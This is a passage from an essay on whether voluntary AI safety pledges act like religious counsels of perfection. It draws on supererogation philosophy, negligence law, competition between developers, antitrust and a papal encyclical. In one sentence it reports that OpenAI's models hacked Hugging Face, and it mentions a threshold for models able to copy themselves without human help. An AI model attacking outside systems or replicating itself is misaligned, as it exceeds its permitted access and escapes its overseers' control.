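Making a pledge can also help a company shape the law that eventually replaces the pledge. When the White House announced its commitments in July 2023, Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at Berkeley, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in the same article that the wording was vague because it reflected what the companies would accept. She thought the government should regulate the companies, not negotiate with them.

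SB 53 gives this criticism some support. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it, and said that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. Anthropic preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the California bill that failed the year before. A critic can say that the companies first chose a standard that suited them and then helped turn it into law.

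But legislators had good reason to consult the companies, which know more than anyone else about testing these models. They would probably have done so even if no company had signed a pledge. A practice that several developers already follow is also easier to require, because none of them can claim it is impossible. The pledges may therefore have made a law easier to pass while limiting how much it required.

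### How developers have lobbied

The best evidence that AI pledges serve as an excuse for weak law would be a company or official using them to argue against binding rules. The British government came close in 2024 when it answered a question about the lower standard by pointing to the higher one, saying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". However, it did not oppose any particular law.

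In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its models before major releases. The following year, Senator Scott Wiener proposed a California bill that would have made safety testing compulsory for some models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill hard, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, and the governor vetoed it. A company that wanted credit for testing and the freedom to stop would behave this way, but so might one that objected only to other parts of the bill or to how the state would enforce it.

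OpenAI did not support Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, until the governor had signed it. In August 2025 it had written to the governor that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but "early-stage teams often cannot".

A year later, after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as well as after release, and strengthening cybersecurity rules throughout development. The Next Web reports that no other major AI developer had asked for changes to the law. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also called for a national law with compulsory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

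Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes an objection from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. He said the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025. Kimura added that the duties might be necessary anyway.

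Other critics questioned whether OpenAI deserved credit for the request. Pranav Dixit, a journalist at Business Insider, gave the cynical reading that OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the proposal because officials are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California rejected its request to make this monitoring mandatory.

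Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained more broadly that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. A company that complains about a reckless race while opposing basic rules is using its stated concern in the way described in the fourth charge.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is the best evidence against that charge. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. It was using the weakness of voluntary standards, including its own, as a reason to make some of them compulsory. It also asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, because it already did most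 of what SB 53 required. Still, a company that wanted its voluntary policy to replace law would have had no reason to support the bill.

### One company with two standards

In Bonhoeffer's account, the monks and the laypeople they excused were different people. A monk's poverty did not reduce a merchant's wealth, so the church could have strict monasteries alongside lax parishes. A frontier developer, by contrast, is subject to the law and also adopts a higher standard for the same models.

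This weakens the charge against a sincere developer. Bonhoeffer's criticism was strongest when the monks kept their vows. But a developer that follows its stricter policy for a model makes that model safer, whatever the law requires, and leaves less bad conduct to excuse. If the developer ignores its policy, its fault is closer to the one Melanchthon found in the monks.

A company can still use the higher standard as an excuse when the standard covers only some of what it does. A developer might guard carefully against biological weapons and then use the goodwill to deflect complaints about privacy or harm to children. Members of Responsible Care seem to have had a similarly mixed record, with fewer accidents than non-members but no faster progress on pollution.

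A company can also move from the higher standard to the lower one. A monk who left his monastery visibly became an ordinary layman, but a developer that drops a pledge keeps its name, its customers and much of the reputation it built while the pledge was in force. Because the same company has held both standards, it can more easily carry credit from the higher to the lower, without anything like a treasury of merits.

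Bonhoeffer's criticism applies again across the whole industry, where the careful and careless companies are different parties. Barnett and King found that chemical companies outside Responsible Care shared in the calm it created. In AI, a government could point to the most careful developer as proof that the industry can regulate itself, and so leave the others alone. A Google DeepMind employee who supported government intervention saw the flaw in this after OpenAI slowed some of its training in August. The employee told Business Insider that only the leaders were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

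## Where the comparison fails: harm to others, promises and competition

The Google DeepMind employee who asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily assumed that slowing down is optional. Catholic counsels are optional too, but a monk who gives up his property does so mainly for the good of his own soul. A developer that guards its models against theft and misuse mostly protects strangers. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about when a person may decline to help strangers, and their work shows where safety pledges differ from counsels.

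### The soldier and the grenade

The British philosopher J. O. Urmson began the modern debate in 1958 with a paper on saints and heroes. Moral philosophers had usually sorted acts into three classes: duties, wrongs, and acts that are neither good nor bad. Urmson thought this left out the soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades, and the doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. Both do something very good, but neither would have neglected a duty by holding back.

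David Heyd's *Supererogation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) discusses definitions of supererogatory acts, such as "good to do but not wrong not to do". On the view Heyd has defended, the person must also choose the act freely and intend to benefit someone else. Someone who declines needs no excuse and wrongs nobody, because nobody had a claim on him.

Heyd notes that the Christian tradition's examples are piety and chastity, while those of modern philosophers are extreme forms of generosity. The fact that safety measures protect other people therefore does not by itself make them obligatory, since the soldier protects other people as well.

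The important difference is that somebody else threw the grenade. If the soldier had pulled the pin himself to show off, he would owe his comrades whatever he could do to save them, and it would hardly be a gift. A developer is more like that soldier, because much of the danger that a safety framework addresses comes from the developer's own model.

Companies can sometimes act like the first soldier. In 1982 someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and its maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled the product at enormous cost. Heyd reports that lawyers, consumers and even the media had not thought the recall morally necessary. A developer is in a similar position when a criminal gets round its filters and misuses a model, except that the developer knows beforehand that people will try. Anthropic's RSP, for example, refers to "continually adaptive attackers". A company that expects tampering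 has more reason to guard against it than one that has never seen it.

Some philosophers reject the fourth class. In *Saints and Heroes*, a reply to Urmson with the same title, Pybus (1982) argued that Urmson's cases fit within the traditional three classes. Heyd lists Pybus among those who think every morally good act is a duty, which was also Luther's view. On a middle view, apparently the most common, heroic acts are weaker duties, and people may be excused from them because of the sacrifice or danger involved.

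The choice between these views affects what a developer has to explain. A developer can decline a purely optional precaution without explanation, but if the precaution was a duty with a possible excuse, the developer has to show that the cost really was too high, and other people may examine its figures. Anthropic is already closer to the second view, since it has promised to explain in its Risk Reports why the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

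### Other people's risks

The rich young man risked only his own perfection, and the martyr Vitoria admired gave up only his right to defend himself. Luther likewise held that a Christian may not give away what belongs to his neighbour.

A company that accepts a small chance of catastrophe to release a model sooner is risking what belongs to other people. Its staff and shareholders may have agreed to the risk, but a farmer in a country where the company sells nothing has not, and he will see none of the profit.

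The company can rightly answer that people live with many risks they never agreed to, such as those from dams and flight paths, and that they benefit from the electricity and the travel. Powerful AI may likewise bring the farmer better medicine. But a public authority normally decides how safe a dam or an aircraft has to be, on behalf of the people it could kill, so the builder does not get to set the minimum alone and call anything beyond it generosity.

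Part of the confusion comes from the word "ought". Heyd contrasts telling someone he ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition, which is advice, with telling him he ought to attend the next faculty meeting, which may be a requirement. People also use the word without addressing anyone, as when they say the weather ought to be nice for a picnic. A particular person has a duty to bring about a good outcome only if he stands in some special relation to it.

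Anthropic's RSP phrases its recommendations to the industry as what "a frontier developer should" do. A developer has no more responsibility than any other rich company for some outcomes, such as a world better prepared for epidemics, so "should" can only be advice about those. But it has a special responsibility for harm done with its own model, which makes "should" a requirement there.

### How much care is enough

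Putting the public at risk does not by itself oblige a developer to take every precaution it can think of. A driver puts pedestrians at risk, so he owes them working brakes and his full attention, but he doesn't have to drive at ten miles an hour on an empty road. If he does, he is doing more than he owes. The same should be true of AI, unless people have a right to face no risk at all from anyone, which would also rule out driving.

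Judge Learned Hand gave American courts a rough way to draw this line in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Under his test, a person is careless if he skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

Invented numbers show how Hand's test might work for a developer. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage and has a 0.2% chance of happening. A $50 million safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of expected damage (0.1% of $100 billion), so the developer owes it to the public. A further $500 million safeguard would lower the chance from 0.1% to 0.09%, preventing only $10 million of expected damage, so the developer may decline it. If the developer buys it anyway, it has gone beyond its duty.

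Hand's test has weaknesses when the harm is a catastrophe. Nobody knows the probabilities to within a factor of ten. Money is a poor measure of a million deaths, and a company worth less than the damage would never pay for all of it, so its own estimate of its losses will be too low. The test also counts a dollar of the company's costs the same as a dollar of harm to a stranger, although the stranger gets none of the gain. A stricter rule could count harm to outsiders ten times over. Even then, the second safeguard would cost $500 million to prevent harm counted at $100 million, so it would remain optional.

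So some safety measures can exceed any reasonable duty. The clearest ones reduce dangers that the developer did not create. For example, if Anthropic's models become able to replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, the company plans to share recommendations with policymakers for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats early. Better detection would also protect people from attackers who had never used an Anthropic model.

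Heyd mentions a nurse who brings a patient books from home. Her profession does not require this, though she is still acting as a nurse when she does it. It does require her to give the patient the right medicine. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and protecting it from theft seem much more like giving the right medicine than like bringing books. The EU's AI Act already requires both from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Where no law requires these measures, a company can truthfully call them voluntary, but it may still have a duty to take them.

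Philosophers offer no precise rule for the cases in between. Heyd concedes that there are "no easy criteria" for those who think optional goods have a value of their own. Aquinas had the same difficulty with the merchant's surplus and left it to good judgment, beginning with the merchant's own. A merchant who judged badly left some poor people without alms they were owed, but a developer that judges badly may not get a chance to correct itself. That is a reason to let somebody else decide what is required.

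### What a promise adds

A company can also acquire a duty by promising something it did not owe. According to Heyd, making a promise goes beyond duty, but keeping it is a duty. For example, nobody has to offer a friend a lift to the airport in the middle of the night, but someone who has offered must turn up once the friend has stopped looking for a taxi.

This has led to a puzzle about whether anyone can promise to do more than duty requires. Someone who keeps such a promise is only doing his duty, so he seems not to have done anything extra. Heyd answers that giving someone a lift at night is optional in general, but promising a particular lift makes that one obligatory. Aquinas had said much the same about vows.

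Safety pledges are like vows in that a developer that promises more than reasonable care demands can no longer call the extra part optional, even if no court would enforce it. They differ in who can release the promisor. A friend who was promised a ride to the airport can release the driver by saying he has found another way there, and God's representative can release a monk from his vow. But when a company makes a promise to the public, no particular person has received it, so no particular person can release the company.

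A company is not entitled to release itself from a promise just because nobody else can release it. It made the promise so that people could rely on it, and they can still be let down. If a company has to withdraw a promise, it can at least do so early enough for employees, customers and governments to make other plans. Whatever his reason, a friend who cancels a lift the evening before has behaved better than one who cancels at four in the morning.

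A company can also promise less in the first place. Anthropic says in the RSP that it will keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or track and report any noteworthy changes. If it drops a safeguard and says so in its next report, it has kept this commitment. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not add significantly to the danger. This is mainly a promise of candour, which is worth having, but it does not guarantee that the safeguards will stay.

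Sometimes it is right to break a promise. In an example that Heyd takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, someone who has promised to meet a friend in a café passes a burning house with a child inside. He may risk his life to save the child and miss the appointment. He may also decide that the risk is too great and go on to the café. But he may not skip the appointment and leave the child in the fire, because only attempting the rescue excuses him from his promise.

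Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly on the grounds that a company at the front can do safety research and work for the public benefit. If that is the reason, it excuses the company only to the extent that it does the research and produces the benefit. A developer that dropped the pledge and then spent the time on faster models would have broken its promise without doing the work that was supposed to justify breaking it.

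### When half a good deed is wrong

Duties can also arise within an optional act, without any promise. Joe Horton described the best-known case in his 2017 paper "The All or Nothing Problem". Pummer (2019) sets out the problem and tries to solve it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children are about to die. A bystander can do nothing, save one child and lose both his arms, or save both children and lose both his arms.

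It seems permissible for the bystander to save neither child, because losing one's arms is a terrible sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Horton noticed that these two judgments together seem to imply that the bystander ought to save neither child rather than only one. That is hard to accept, because one more child would die.

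Horton's solution depends on what the bystander is willing to do. If he isn't willing to give up his arms, he may do nothing. If he is willing to give them up to save one child, he can no longer cite his arms as a reason for leaving the other, so he ought to save both. If he won't save both, he should still save one.

Pummer finds two difficulties in Horton's reasoning. It implies that nobody ever makes a sacrifice beyond duty, because anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it and so had a duty to make it. It also seems unfair to generous people. If two bystanders both keep their arms, it implies that the one who had been willing to lose them did wrong and the one who never considered it did not.

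Pummer prefers to say that a person who is not going to do the best thing may still be permitted to do the next best. He tests this with a grimmer case in which a person can press one of two buttons. The first saves a hundred children, and the second saves the same hundred and also keeps another child from losing a foot. Either button drops the person into a pit of hot coals, where he dies in agony, and he is not required to press either. Pressing the first seems wrong, since he could have saved the foot with no further sacrifice, but it would be absurd to tell him to let the hundred die unless he saves the foot too.

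"We didn't have to do any of this" is an incomplete defence for a developer. Suppose a company owes nobody an outside security review but decides to buy one, and the reviewers would examine both of its data centres for the same fee. If the company has them look at only one, people can fairly ask why. The question may still be fair if including the second would cost slightly more. Heyd cites a case in which a donor can save 101 people by giving $10,000 or 200 people by giving $10,050. He need not give anything, but if he is giving $10,000, it is reasonable to expect the other $50.

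Anthropic's decision to delay its next model may be an example. A six-week delay is a large sacrifice, and publishing the test that will end it seems to be a small further one. If so, the company may owe the public that test, even if it was never obliged to delay. It could reply that publishing the test might reveal its security weaknesses or commit it to a standard it does not yet understand. Those would be real drawbacks, and Horton's argument is weaker the more serious they are.

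Pummer's conditional permission is also useful to the companies' critics. A developer that publishes a weak safety framework gives them something to attack, while one that publishes nothing may escape notice. Critics who treat the weak framework as worse than none are in effect telling the bystander to save neither child. They can avoid this by saying that the framework is better than nothing but still falls short. All of this applies only where doing nothing was permissible, so it doesn't cover a developer that does only half of what it owes.

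### When one company stops and another does not

Competition makes a developer's restraint different from a monk's poverty. A monk who gives up his house does not make his neighbour greedier or more dangerous, but if a developer stops work, its customers, investors and engineers may go to a rival that takes less care.

Anthropic bases its case against pausing unilaterally on this difference. It argues that the public should care about the total danger from all developers, not any one company's share. That total could rise if only the careful companies pause.

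A simple example shows when this would be true. The numbers are invented. Company A is careful, and over the next year its work carries a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Company B is careless, and its work carries a 3% chance. If A pauses for the year, its own figure falls to 0.2%, because people are still using its existing models. (With chances this small, adding them together is accurate enough.)

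| Invented scenario | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| A pauses, and B gains a little | 0.2% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| A pauses, and B gains a lot | 0.2% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Both pause | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

A's pause removes 0.8 percentage points of risk at A. It makes the world safer only if it adds less than that at B. In the second row, B gains some of A's customers and takes slightly more risks, which adds 0.5 points, so total risk falls. In the third row, B also hires A's best engineers and no longer has A's safety research to copy. That adds 1.2 points, so total risk rises.

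If the third row is right, pausing alone is not a higher standard that A has declined, because it would make things worse, and an act must be good to go beyond duty. No counsel has this effect. Catholic teaching allows that poverty may not suit everyone, but a man who takes it up does not make his neighbours worse Christians.

The argument depends heavily on the figure for B, which could be low for several reasons. A company that has just lost its closest competitor may feel less pressure to hurry. If A was well ahead, B may have to spend the year catching up, and A's absence may add no danger. Anthropic still promises to delay in roughly this situation. A pause might also frighten governments into acting. In the third row, a one-in-eight chance that A's pause led to a law cutting B's risk to 1% would bring the expected total back down to 4%, the same as if A had carried on.

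Nobody can measure these effects well, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to favor the third row. Anthropic has accepted rules that make it somewhat harder to use competitors as an all-purpose excuse. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high, and it justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with rivals, its Risk Report must describe what it knows about those rivals and how the comparison affected its conclusion. The report must also list what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

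People also disagree about the more basic question of whether A may count B's conduct at all. A factory owner who poisons a river is responsible for that poison, even if a dirtier factory would otherwise have taken his orders. On this view, A is responsible for the 1% and B for the 3%, and A may not put people in danger merely to keep B from putting them in more. Someone who cares only about the total will disagree, and in the third row the people downstream would side with him, since they would rather have the cleaner factory open.

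They would also want it to clean its waste. Even if the argument from competition succeeds, it is about stopping, and it gives a developer little reason to test its models less thoroughly or let its staff copy the weights. Expensive safeguards may slow a company down somewhat, but most don't make its customers switch to a rival.

### Conditional promises and the antitrust suit

In the invented example, the best result by far comes when both companies pause. Neither can achieve this alone, but each could promise to pause if the other does. Anthropic's promises about competitors are partly conditional in this way. A monk doesn't need such a promise, because his poverty is worth as much to him whether or not others give up their wealth.

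Conditional promises fail easily. If each of two companies promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can carry on without breaking their word, so they need an agreed date or someone to give the signal. Each must also be able to check that the other has stopped. If there are more than two companies and each promises to stop only if all its competitors do, the least willing company can keep the rest from stopping.

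Antitrust law also forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made such an agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI down, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said companies could work on safety without waiting for one.

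Even if the suit fails, it shows a real difficulty. Several executives can each say that the industry should slow down without having agreed to anything. A conditional promise such as "We will stop if you stop" best addresses the problem of competition, but it is also the most likely to prompt a lawsuit because it sounds much more like an offer.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published that November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because companies could use safety talks to protect their prices or keep out newcomers. A law that made every developer pause under the same conditions would avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying the state rather than agreeing with one another.

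### Safeguards that nobody has proved

The best argument for leaving some standards optional is that developers don't yet know exactly what those standards should require. Anthropic says in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will make it safe. It has found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It admits that this creates another problem, because companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument.

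The policy's history gives this caution some support. The 2023 version set a threshold that would have required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had in mind did not require those safeguards, and it made the threshold a prompt for further testing instead. It also dropped a rule to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities during tests, because it found that specific methods could go out of date. If a legislature had copied both rules in 2023, developers might have spent years following them with little benefit.

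Anthropic judged these matters itself, and it had an interest in lighter rules. A legislature could also have amended the law, though more slowly. Still, if every company had to use the same safeguards from the start, it would probably be hard to learn which ones work.

A developer that is unsure whether a precaution is a duty can sensibly take it anyway if it costs only the company's money, since doing more than duty requires is not wrong in that case. This reasoning doesn't help when a pause in development may increase the danger elsewhere, because either pausing or continuing could be wrong.

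But the aim remains obligatory even when the method is uncertain. A doctor who does not know which of two drugs works better may choose either, but must treat the patient. Similarly, a government could require developers to keep the risk low but let them try different methods, much as the European Union does with its code of practice. It could also set a date for deciding whether to require a given safeguard, leave it optional or abandon it. Poverty has been a counsel for two thousand years, and nobody expects new evidence to make it compulsory. An experimental safeguard, by contrast, should stay optional only until it is known whether it works.

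### Leo XIV's encyclical

The Catholic Church has said what it wants from AI law, but not through the doctrine of counsels. On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which announced its release ten days later, notes that he signed it 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum novarum*, his letter on workers and capital.

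Leo calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users", and for politicians who do not give up their responsibility, according to The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology*. He asks states to "disarm AI", meaning that they should take control of it away from purely military and economic interests and place it under rules that serve the common good. He also addresses the heads of the largest AI companies directly, and objects that a few firms are setting norms for the whole world. He thinks AI will deepen inequality and concentrate power without enforceable limits.

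Leo is writing about what states and companies owe to everyone else, so he is not applying the doctrine of counsels, which concerns how a person may seek perfection. His concerns also extend well beyond catastrophe to children, democratic debate and people who lose the desire for human company. But the pope asks for limits that someone can enforce, which gives little support to a Catholic who wants to defend voluntary AI safety by comparing it to the counsels.

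Leo had reason from an earlier Vatican initiative to prefer law to pledges. The Next Web reports that his encyclical supersedes the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which critics had faulted for having no means of enforcement. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued at the encyclical's launch that AI companies cannot steer AI by themselves. Like the Rome Call, the encyclical has no legal force outside the church, so any enforceable limits will have to come from governments.
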